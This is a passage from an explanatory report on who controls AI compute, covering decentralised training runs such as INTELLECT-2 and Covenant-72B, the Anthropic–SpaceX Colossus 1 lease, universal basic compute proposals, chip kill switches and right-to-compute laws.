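McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts helped most on the exam and medical questions, which a model can answer from scratch each time, and least on tasks such as programming, where the model builds on its earlier steps. For those tasks, the hundred servers would be a poor substitute for one machine that could keep working on the same attempt.

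The other possible benefit is more competition. Traditional software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to supply to one more customer, which favours a few large companies. If running the model becomes the main expense, a smaller company with a well-chosen market may compete more easily. It still has to buy chips and electricity, which a busy data centre can use more efficiently.

The most general reply is that efficiency gains reach everyone. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such gains. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everyone can get better performance from the compute they already have. Those with the most compute can therefore reach new capabilities first, even while older ones spread. The paper is about the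 cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to inference.

If efficiency triples, a household with one unit of compute and a developer with 10,000 can do what 3 and 30,000 units could do before. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a pattern often found in experiments, in which each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by the same number of points. If each tenfold increase adds five points, both sides gain 2.4 points and the developer stays 20 points ahead. The household catches up only on tasks where the developer's accuracy has reached a ceiling.

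In practice developers also keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Greater efficiency would account for the remaining factor of about 1.8. A household that kept its old hardware and got the full benefit of that efficiency would gain 1.2 points in the example, while a developer whose capacity grew 4.6-fold would gain 3.3. The household would get better answers than the year before but fall about two points further behind the developer.

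## INTELLECT-2: training on scattered machines

People who own inference hardware still depend on someone else to train new models. That would change if they could link their machines over the internet and train models together. In 2025 Prime Intellect, which develops software for this, tried it with a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2. Outside contributors did most of the computing, while Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own cluster.

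Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained, and spent two weeks trying to improve its mathematics and programming (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025).

### How the work was divided

The project used reinforcement learning on 285,000 problems whose answers a computer could check. Each round had five steps:

1. The training cluster sent its latest weights, a 62 GB file, to the contributors' machines. This took 14 minutes on average.
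2. The contributors' machines ran the model on 256 problems and produced 16 answers to each.
3. A program scored each answer as right or wrong, with a small penalty if its length missed a target.
4. Prime Intellect's validators checked that the contributors had run the correct model.
5. The training cluster changed the weights to make the better answers in each group of 16 more likely.

The contributors' machines only did inference. They computed no gradients and never communicated with each other, so even chips that can't train a model could in principle do this work.

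While the cluster trained the model on one batch, contributors produced the next with weights that were two or more rounds old. In a test on a much smaller model, training worked as well with weights up to four rounds out of date as with current ones.

Inference took about four times as much compute as training, although generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on one. The main reason is that many answers couldn't be used for training. If all 16 answers to a problem were right, or all were wrong, there was no basis for favouring any of them, so the cluster discarded the group and waited for more. On the 2N and 6N approximations, a ratio of four to one would mean that contributors generated about 12 tokens for every token the cluster trained on.

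### Who could contribute

More than 800 machines took part in training INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or username, so some of them probably supplied many machines each.

The INTELLECT-2 paper says that consumer graphics cards can do the inference, but one card wouldn't have been enough. Contributors ran the model at 16 bits, and the weights alone would have exceeded the combined 48 GB of memory on Hegghammer's two gaming cards. A 4-bit version would have fitted, but the validators' checks are designed to detect it.

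A home connection would also have been an obstacle. At 100 megabits a second, each new version of the weights would have taken 83 minutes to download, while the cluster took only about 22 minutes to train on a batch. The contributor's answers would have been several rounds out of date, and Prime Intellect usually discarded answers from old weights. The project suited someone with several data-centre chips and a fast connection much better than an ordinary household.

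### Checking the contributions

A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model, or spoil the training with false results. Prime Intellect's main defence was TOPLOC. As a contributor's machine generates an answer, it records a fingerprint of the model's internal activity every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. The validator already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens at once, up to 100 times faster than the contributor generated them. It can also check a random sample instead of every answer, because contributors don't know which ones it will choose.

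Other checks caught contributors who cut answers short to save work. A formula assigned the problems, so contributors could not pick easy ones. Prime Intellect penalised and removed machines that failed the checks.

Prime Intellect also ran the training cluster, the validators, the servers that distributed the weights, and the system that assigned work. It planned to decentralise some of this later, but until then it could have stopped the project or changed its goals without the contributors' consent. Contributors would still have had the last weights they had downloaded.

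### What improved

| Benchmark | Task | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains were small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so an increase of 2.2 points amounts to less than one extra problem solved. The model became slightly worse at following instructions, probably because Prime Intellect trained it only on mathematics and programming. It also didn't learn to control the length of its reasoning, the project's other aim.

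Jaghouar and colleagues think QwQ-32B was hard to improve because Alibaba had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning. They suggest starting from a better model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Contributors would still depend on a central trainer to publish the starting weights, and China's export rules may affect that supply.

INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that scattered machines can do most of the computing in reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence that a pool of such machines can produce a model people would choose over the model it started with.

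### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips over two months. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, *INTELLECT-3*, 2025). It also started from the weights of another company's model, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air.

INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and did better on a programming test than Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model. Prime Intellect also had a newer starting model and better training problems, so these results don't prove that central training works better.

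The size of the weights is one likely reason for using a single cluster. They take up 212 GB at 16 bits, so sending each new version at INTELLECT-2's average speed would take about 48 minutes. The cluster's internal network, which Prime Intellect tested at 160 GB a second or more, could send the same file in under two seconds. A company that controls all the machines also doesn't have to check them for cheating.

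Epoch AI thinks the success of INTELLECT-3 will help larger distributed projects, since Prime Intellect released the software it used. But Prime Intellect, though committed to distributed training, still preferred a central cluster for its strongest model.

### Pre-training with less communication

To stop relying on other people's weights, a pool has to do its own pre-training, which is much harder to distribute because the machines have to combine their gradients. Even for a 10-billion-parameter model, each machine would have to send 20 GB. That takes about 27 minutes at 100 megabits a second, too long to repeat after every step.

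DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes exchanges much less frequent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Every machine, or group of machines, starts with the same weights.
2. Each one trains alone on its own data for H steps, where H may be 100 or more.
3. Each one subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
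4. The machines average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights. Then they begin again.

With M machines, the average difference is:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum of (starting weights − new weights) over all machines

If the machines only subtracted Δ from the starting weights, they would get the average of their M models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. This gives much better results than plain averaging.

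INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect pre-trained over the internet in 2024, shows how much time machines can save by exchanging data less often. Its machines took about 38 minutes for 100 steps, or 23 seconds a step. If they had sent 20 GB at 100 megabits a second after every step, they would have spent only 1.4 per cent of their time training. Exchanging every 100 steps would have raised that share to 59 per cent, and exchanging every 500 steps would have raised it to 88 per cent. Prime Intellect exchanged data every 100 steps and compressed it, which brought the actual share to 82 per cent.

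The drawback is that the machines' models drift apart between exchanges. The original DiLoCo paper reported only a small loss of quality with 500 steps between exchanges, but *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a larger one. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 100-megabit connections, exchanging every 500 steps instead of every 100 raised the share of time spent training from 36 to 74 per cent. But perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 18.7 to 22.7 (lower is better). These were short runs on a small model, so the loss of quality may be smaller in a long run.

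Adding machines also reduces model quality. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one machine to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a pool of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a central cluster to train an equally good model.

### The largest distributed runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described what was, in March of that year, the largest collaborative training run over the internet. The model, also called Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join the run, but they needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and no more than 20 participants could contribute to each update.

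The participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates. They sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This reduced each participant's upload from 288 GB to about 2 GB, and the exchange took 70 seconds on average. Each participant also had to download the others' updates, up to about 37 GB in total. This would take ten minutes at the 500 megabits a second that Lidin and colleagues assume, so the participants probably had much faster connections.

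A validator measured whether each update made the model better at predicting text. If an update helped more with random text than with the text assigned to the participant who submitted it, the validator gave it a negative score, since the participant might have copied someone else's work. The system paid for useful contributions through a blockchain.

The finished model was about as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model that people could already download in 2023. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2, but did worse on some other tests. Meta had trained Llama 2 on almost twice as many tokens, so distributed training doesn't seem to have wasted much of Covenant's compute.

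Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters, on more ordinary hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the 40-day run, which used 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Each machine held only one of seven consecutive groups of layers, so it didn't need enough memory for the whole model. A coordinating program sent each batch of text through one machine per group and then sent the gradients back in reverse order. If a machine dropped out, the program chose another that held the same layers. The pool processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s.

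By the 6ND formula, all these runs were tiny compared with those of the leading developers.

| Training run | Where | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Internet, mostly consumer cards | 2.6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, data-centre chips | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, data-centre chips | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Largest Chinese runs | Central | About 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | Central | Several times 10²⁶ |

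At its average rate, the Pluralis pool would need about 51 years to perform the 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the example run at the start of this reference.

### Could pools catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. But they were growing about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

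gap after t years = 1,000 ÷ 4ᵗ

The gap closes in about five years by this formula, and Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half. A training run of about 10²⁵ operations by March 2027 would keep Covenant-72B's successors on the trend.

Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. It expects engineers to solve most of the bandwidth problems, but thinks pools will struggle to attract enough hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest collaborative computing project to date. At its peak speed it could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network is much larger. It has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier run. But Bitcoin miners expect to earn money, and to attract as much hardware, a pool would have to pay its contributors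 too. Epoch AI concludes that pools are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

Better algorithms for distributed training may help the largest developers as much as the pools, because central trainers can use them too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from big companies that spread a run over several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Google DeepMind's latest version of DiLoCo lets most chips continue when some fail. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips, dividing them into 16 independent groups raised the share of useful work from 40 to 86 per cent.

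### What pooled hardware can do now

INTELLECT-2 showed that pools of scattered machines can already adapt existing models, though a single server is often enough for a small fine-tuning job. Cursor did a more ambitious adaptation when it built a model on Kimi, but it had far more training compute than most compute owners have.

Updating a model's general knowledge takes more work, because it requires continued pre-training on recent text. Training Qwen3.8-27B on another 100 billion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²² operations. The Pluralis pool could do this in about 25 days if it were equally efficient with the larger model. None of the runs described here did this, but the amount of compute is realistic.

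For now, the open models most worth updating are also the hardest for pools to train. Kimi K3, for example, would be much harder to update. Covenant's method requires every participant to hold the whole model, and K3's weights alone take up 5,600 GB at 16 bits, more than twice the memory of a server with eight B300s. A pool could split the model as Pluralis did, but Pluralis has demonstrated this only on a model with about a 300th of K3's parameters. Reinforcement learning would also be slow, because each new copy of K3's 1.56 TB file would take almost six hours to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. Sending only compressed changes could shorten this.

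Pools can also train a modest model from scratch, but not a frontier one. If developers stopped releasing new open weights, a pool would do better to continue training the last good model than to start over.

Some inference hardware can already help train models across scattered machines. A town council that bought eight B300s to run K3 would exceed Covenant's minimum hardware requirement and could contribute the server at night. People with gaming cards could join a project like Pluralis's, and those whose chips only do inference could generate answers for reinforcement learning.

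Contributors also need a reason to take part. Covenant AI published its weights, so people who contributed nothing can use the model as freely as those who supplied the chips. Avraham and colleagues want to avoid this by ensuring no participant ever holds the complete weights. The group could then charge for the model and share the income. But a contributor who left the group, or whom the group excluded, would have no copy to run on their own.

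## Universal basic compute and the Colossus 1 lease: owning a share of the hardware

Some proposals for universal basic compute would give everyone a share of the compute in large data centres. The value of a share would depend on its terms. Even leading AI companies rely on contracts for most of their hardware, and those contracts can be short. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude.

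### The terms of the lease

Anthropic announced that it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power relative to one Nvidia H100 chip. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits the same day, so it wanted the capacity at least partly for inference.

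The two companies changed the terms within months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| Term | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price at full capacity | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Planned end | May 2029 | 2029 |
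| Earliest notice to cancel | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice, for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

The June price works out to $5.27 per chip per hour for about 325,000 chips in Colossus 1 and its newer neighbour, Colossus II. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

SpaceX had committed to the deal for only about six months, although headlines called it a three-year deal. Elon Musk described it as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became very scarce. Fortune (2026) reported that he also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The formal press release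 didn't mention that right.

Under the October terms, the first agreement could end in April 2027 and the second by the end of June. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report of a cancellation notice by mid-November. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts had claimed that the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, but he expected the opposite.

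### Who needs whom

At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter. Its entire bill for compute was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so SpaceX is becoming one of its most important suppliers. How badly SpaceX could hurt it by cancelling depends on how fast Anthropic could find other chips:

months without the capacity = months needed to replace it − months of notice

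If Anthropic needed six months to replace the chips, it would go without them for three months, and could tighten its customers' usage limits or delay a training run in that time. If it needed only two months, the threat would still mean some expense and a good deal of trouble, but Anthropic wouldn't run short. Epoch AI reports that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But a company has to get the chips before it can install them, and in 2026 chips were scarce enough to push rental prices up by about 30 per cent.

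SpaceX would lose a lot of money by cancelling. Anthropic brought in about $5 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, and had overtaken the US government as its biggest customer, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX's accounts call the customer only "Customer B", so Stanciuc relies on a Bloomberg report to identify it as Anthropic.

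SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else. This is plausible, because SpaceX also rents compute to Google and the start-up Reflection AI, according to 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. But SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on the contract, because a company normally has to file any contract on which its business substantially depends.

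SpaceX had less use for Colossus 1 itself. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), delays and mismatched chips caused trouble when the company tried to link the building to its other data centres. A tenant that runs Claude inside one building avoids that problem.

The 90-day clause can favour either side, depending on the market for chips. The shortage helps SpaceX, because Anthropic would take longer to find a replacement and SpaceX would find a new tenant sooner. A glut would reverse both effects. Anthropic could then threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowered the rent, and SpaceX might have an expensive empty building.

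Anthropic has protected itself better in its other compute deals. Infobae reports that its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. In return, Anthropic has to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* puts these commitments at $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly and put them in buildings that partners run for it, so it could keep the chips if it lost a building.

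A leading trainer can therefore manage without owning much hardware if it has several suppliers, long contracts and plenty of cash. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A household with a right to a few minutes on a data-centre chip would have none of these protections.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at that point, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

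The companies that use the most compute for frontier models are a different group.

| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Rented |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own |
| Google DeepMind | Probably a little under half of Google's 5 million | Owned by Google |
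| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI | Mostly owned by Meta |

These are rough estimates, and buyers hadn't yet installed all the chips they had bought. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year. Its figures also leave out gaming cards and laptops in people's homes.

The use of AI compute may become more concentrated than its ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration, because growth that fast would soon need more investment than the economy can easily provide.

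A few cloud companies own the chips, and a partly different set of companies is buying up the right to use them. A government that wanted to spread control of compute would therefore have to choose whether to give people the chips themselves or the right to use them.

### Four things that "basic compute" could mean

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested universal basic compute on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. He wondered whether everyone might get a slice of the compute that runs a future model, which he called GPT-7, instead of the cash that the government pays under a universal basic income. People could use their slice, sell it or donate it to cancer research. By 2026 he preferred collective ownership of either compute or equity in companies.

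A slice of GPT-7 is a right to use something that OpenAI controls, and it would also depend on the companies that lease hardware to OpenAI. Collective ownership could put the public in the position of those companies, if it came with the power to decide who uses the chips.

At least four kinds of grant could go by the name of basic compute.

| Grant | What the holder gets | Who can take it away | Need for a trainer's consent |
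|---|---|---|---|
| Usage credits | A certain amount of an AI service | The provider, or a government that gives it orders | Yes, for a closed model |
| Claim on a data centre | Time on the chips, or a share of the rent | The operator, its creditors or the state | Only for closed models and new releases |
| Shares in a company | Dividends, a resale value and perhaps votes | The state; controlling owners can also dilute the shares | No, but shares give no right to use the company's models |
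| Machine at home | A computer that the holder possesses | Someone who finds it and takes it | Only for closed models and new releases |

**Usage credits** are the easiest to hand out, since a provider only has to add a balance to an account, but they are also the easiest to weaken. A provider that promises a million tokens a month can move the holder to a worse model, and one that promises a dollar amount can raise the price per token. Unspent credits would not have given holders access to Fable 5 during its suspension. Credits that any host accepts would be safer, because the holder could spend them on an open-weight model elsewhere.

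The strength of a claim on a data centre depends on the contract. If the operator can end it with 90 days' notice, the holder has the same problem as Anthropic but less money to solve it. A law could make the claim permanent and require any new owner of the building to honour it. Holders could then run published weights without asking a trainer. They could also jointly rent their chips to a trainer on conditions such as publishing the resulting model. A trainer might agree if it urgently needed the chips, but would go elsewhere if it had other offers.

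A company that trains AI models can charge its customers more if it gains power over them, and part of that money may reach its shareholders. Shares in AI companies would therefore give someone who owns a home computer some insurance against the computer becoming obsolete.

But owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily bring control of it. Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public on 19 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate trust elects most of the board. If a government had bought ordinary shares for every citizen that day, the citizens together couldn't have made Anthropic publish a model or keep serving a customer it wanted to drop.

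**A machine at home** gives its owner less computing power for the money but doesn't depend on an operator. Unlike the other three, it can keep running while its owner is in a dispute with every company involved.

### One four-hundredth of a chip

Dividing 20 million H100-equivalents among eight billion people gives each person 1/400 of a chip. That equals the use of a whole chip for 3.6 minutes a day, or about 22 hours a year.

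An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at its peak, so a four-hundredth of one performs 2.5 × 10¹². Inference in a busy data centre might achieve a tenth of that. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, which gives each person a daily allowance of:

- about 400,000 tokens from Qwen3.8-27B, the model that fits on a gaming card
- about 100,000 tokens from Kimi K3, which needs a large server

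Either allowance is plenty for conversation. OpenAI serves around a billion users with roughly half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about one chip for every 1,200 people. An equal share of the world's chips would be about three times what its average user gets. Software agents would use up the allowance much faster. Johnston's agents consumed 11 million tokens in 90 minutes on his HP workstation, which is more than three months of the K3 allowance.

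A home computer can generate more tokens than an equal share of the world's data-centre chips. Hegghammer's two used gaming cards generate 50 tokens a second, so they could produce 400,000 tokens in a little over two hours, and as much as eleven equal shares if they ran all day. However, they can't run K3, and most people don't have £1,500 to spend on them.

Nobody could use their share of a chip alone, because a model has to fit in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a four-hundredth share is 0.2 gigabytes. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B at four bits per weight would need the shares of about 68 people, and K3 would need those of 7,800, before counting the memory that conversations need. In practice, an operator would have to pool the shares and schedule everyone's requests, and could also refuse those requests.

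At the $5.27 an hour that Anthropic agreed to pay in May, a share of 22 hours of chip time would bring in about $115 a year, before electricity and staff costs. That could matter to a family in a poor country, but it wouldn't replace anyone's wages in a rich one.

The world's compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, there would be one H100-equivalent per person after about five and a half years. But the largest developers would presumably have grown too, and many of the benefits of compute come from having more of it than other people. Dividing up all the chips this way also assumes that everyone stops training. Reserving half of them for research would halve each person's share.

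People could pool their shares to train models as well as run them if the chips stayed in one place. Colossus 1 represents the equal shares of 120 million people, about the population of Japan. The example run at the start of this reference, which needed 4,500 to 10,400 chips for ninety days, would take the shares of about two to four million people. The citizens of a small country could therefore train a large model, though with less compute than today's frontier models use, if they held claims on one well-connected cluster and agreed to use it together.

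Anyone designing such a grant faces a difficult choice between keeping the chips together and sending them to people's homes. If the chips stay together, they can still be used for training, but a government or an operator has only one building to control. Chips in people's homes are harder to control, but they are mostly limited to inference.

### How much control each scheme gives

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, look at the same choice for capital in general. They imagine an economy in which AI and robots can do nearly all work, so that most income goes to the owners of machines. They then rank ways of sharing that income by how much control citizens get over the machines, from least to most:

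1. **Philanthropy.** The owners choose to give some of their income away.
2. **Universal basic income.** The state taxes the owners and pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the owners only by voting for governments that regulate and tax them.
3. **Sovereign wealth fund.** The state owns shares, votes on them and distributes the dividends. It keeps these rights even if a company moves abroad.
4. **Universal basic capital.** Citizens own the shares and vote on them directly.
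5. **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Each citizen legally owns some physical equipment and holds a device that can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it.

Trammell and Ho admit that the order isn't strict. An active, democratic wealth fund might have more influence over companies than millions of small shareholders who never vote.

The kill switch is meant to replace the strike. Workers could stop production until they got better wages or the vote, but they lose that bargaining power if robots do the work, as Drago and Laine also argue. A citizen who can turn off some of the robots can again disrupt production, which gives the state a reason to keep its promises. A basic income gives people no such leverage, so they depend on the state continuing to pay them when it no longer needs them.

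Trammell and Ho aren't sure this fear is justified. Every rich country already supports many people whose work the market doesn't value highly, especially the elderly, and nothing rules out doing so indefinitely. Wealthy people also have reasons to enforce the system against each other, since each pays taxes that help catch others who cheat. But a sudden shock or a new deal among the wealthy could end such an arrangement, so one might want a firmer guarantee.

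Even someone who wants that guarantee might prefer cash, since people could use it to buy shares or machines themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to hand out control directly:

- People may save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state.
- Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few rich owners to dominate politics. Individual buyers wouldn't take this benefit into account.
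- A state may be able to manage investments or install switches more cheaply than millions of individuals could.

However, cash lets people buy what they need most. A badly designed switch on critical infrastructure would also be very dangerous, because a hacker who got into the system could turn off everything, including a hospital's computers.

Applied to compute, the switch, like SpaceX's right to cancel, works only if the user of the chips can't easily replace them. A person who turned off a four-hundredth of a chip would achieve nothing, so citizens would have to act together, as strikers do. If holders of 10 per cent of a company's chips switched them off and the company had 15 per cent in reserve, its customers might not notice. A strike would also need to last longer than it took the company to buy or rent other hardware.

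Better engineering would weaken the switches further. A training method that can cope with broken chips, as Google DeepMind's latest version of DiLoCo is meant to, can also cope with chips that their owners have turned off. The switches would be most effective if they covered nearly all of the world's advanced chips, but installing them that widely would require the cooperation of the companies and governments they were supposed to restrain.

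### Taking or cutting off a machine

The state could also act against people who own machines at home, most simply by seizing the hardware. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, but the owner still loses the machine. A few officials with one order can seize a data centre, whereas seizing a million home computers would take a million visits, and many owners would hide theirs. Dispersed hardware therefore protects people best against a government that wants to control everyone at once, but offers little protection to a single dissident whose address the police already know.

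Large sites also depend on visible power supplies. In July 2026 plaintiffs asked a court to make SpaceX turn off the gas turbines that power Colossus II, arguing that it ran them without the necessary permits. 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* suggested that the case could endanger part of the Anthropic contract. Two gaming cards use about 700 watts, less than many kettles, and could run for a few hours a day on solar panels and a battery. A server with eight of the newest chips needs more than ten kilowatts, which is harder to hide and harder to supply without the grid.

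A government may not need to touch the hardware to limit a model's use, because it can ban the model. A ban would stop law-abiding hospitals, schools and businesses from using the model even though their copies still worked. Private individuals might ignore the ban, but they would find it harder to sell what they made with the model or to get help when something went wrong.

### The right to compute

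Montana has tried to limit such restrictions through its Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. The act requires any state or local restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. This standard is close to strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply when a government limits a basic right.

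The Act would help someone in Montana whose town banned private AI servers without a good reason. But it has several limits:

- It protects only lawful purposes, and the legislature can still change what is lawful.
- Its list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances that data centres cause.
- It restricts governments, so a cloud company can still close a customer's account and a developer can still withhold its weights.
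- It can't override federal law, including export controls or a national ban on a model.
- It gives nobody a computer.

The Act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power station, to draw up a risk management policy.

In 2025 Ohio legislators introduced a right-to-compute bill, and New Hampshire legislators proposed adding the right to the state constitution. A constitutional right would be more secure than Montana's, because an ordinary vote of the legislature couldn't repeal it, but federal law would still override it.

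These laws mostly benefit people and companies that already have hardware. The owner of a large data centre can use the same protection as someone with a gaming card, and has more money for lawyers. A right to compute might therefore protect concentrated ownership of hardware as well as widespread ownership.

### Chips that others can locate or disable

Physical possession of a chip is worth less if someone else can control it remotely. The United States has considered a step toward such control to stop smugglers taking advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that export-controlled chips have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have had to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. The bill would also have required the department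 to study further security mechanisms.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs the answer with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or its connection might be bad. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area, but not to a single house.

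Locating a chip doesn't disable it, and its owner can stop it from replying to location checks by unplugging the network cable. Under a stricter design, the manufacturer could build a chip that runs at full speed only while it has a valid digital licence, which would need renewing every few weeks. If the owner went offline or the manufacturer refused to renew the licence, it would expire and the chip would slow down or stop. The owner would therefore depend on the manufacturer much as an API customer depends on a model's developer.

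Nvidia has opposed this kind of control. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have them, because hackers could exploit them. The company also had a commercial reason to say so, since Chinese regulators had summoned it a week earlier to ask whether the chips it sold in China had such features. By December Nvidia had built optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can estimate the chips' location.

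The Chip Security Act dealt with exports, so it would have posed little risk to an American with a gaming card and more to a hospital in Brazil that imported a server. But manufacturers might prefer to put the same circuits in every chip rather than make separate versions for home and abroad, and a later law could then use those circuits for other purposes.

Trammell and Ho's kill switch would need almost the same technology as a chip that the government can disable. In both cases, the chip stops when it receives a signed instruction, so whoever holds the signing key controls it. Citizens who hold the keys can threaten to shut down a company's production, but if the manufacturer keeps a master key, a government can order it to turn off the citizens' chips. Someone who mainly wants to keep a model running should therefore avoid switches and buy a machine that works offline indefinitely. That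 machine would protect its owner's access to the model, but turning it off would put no pressure on anyone else.
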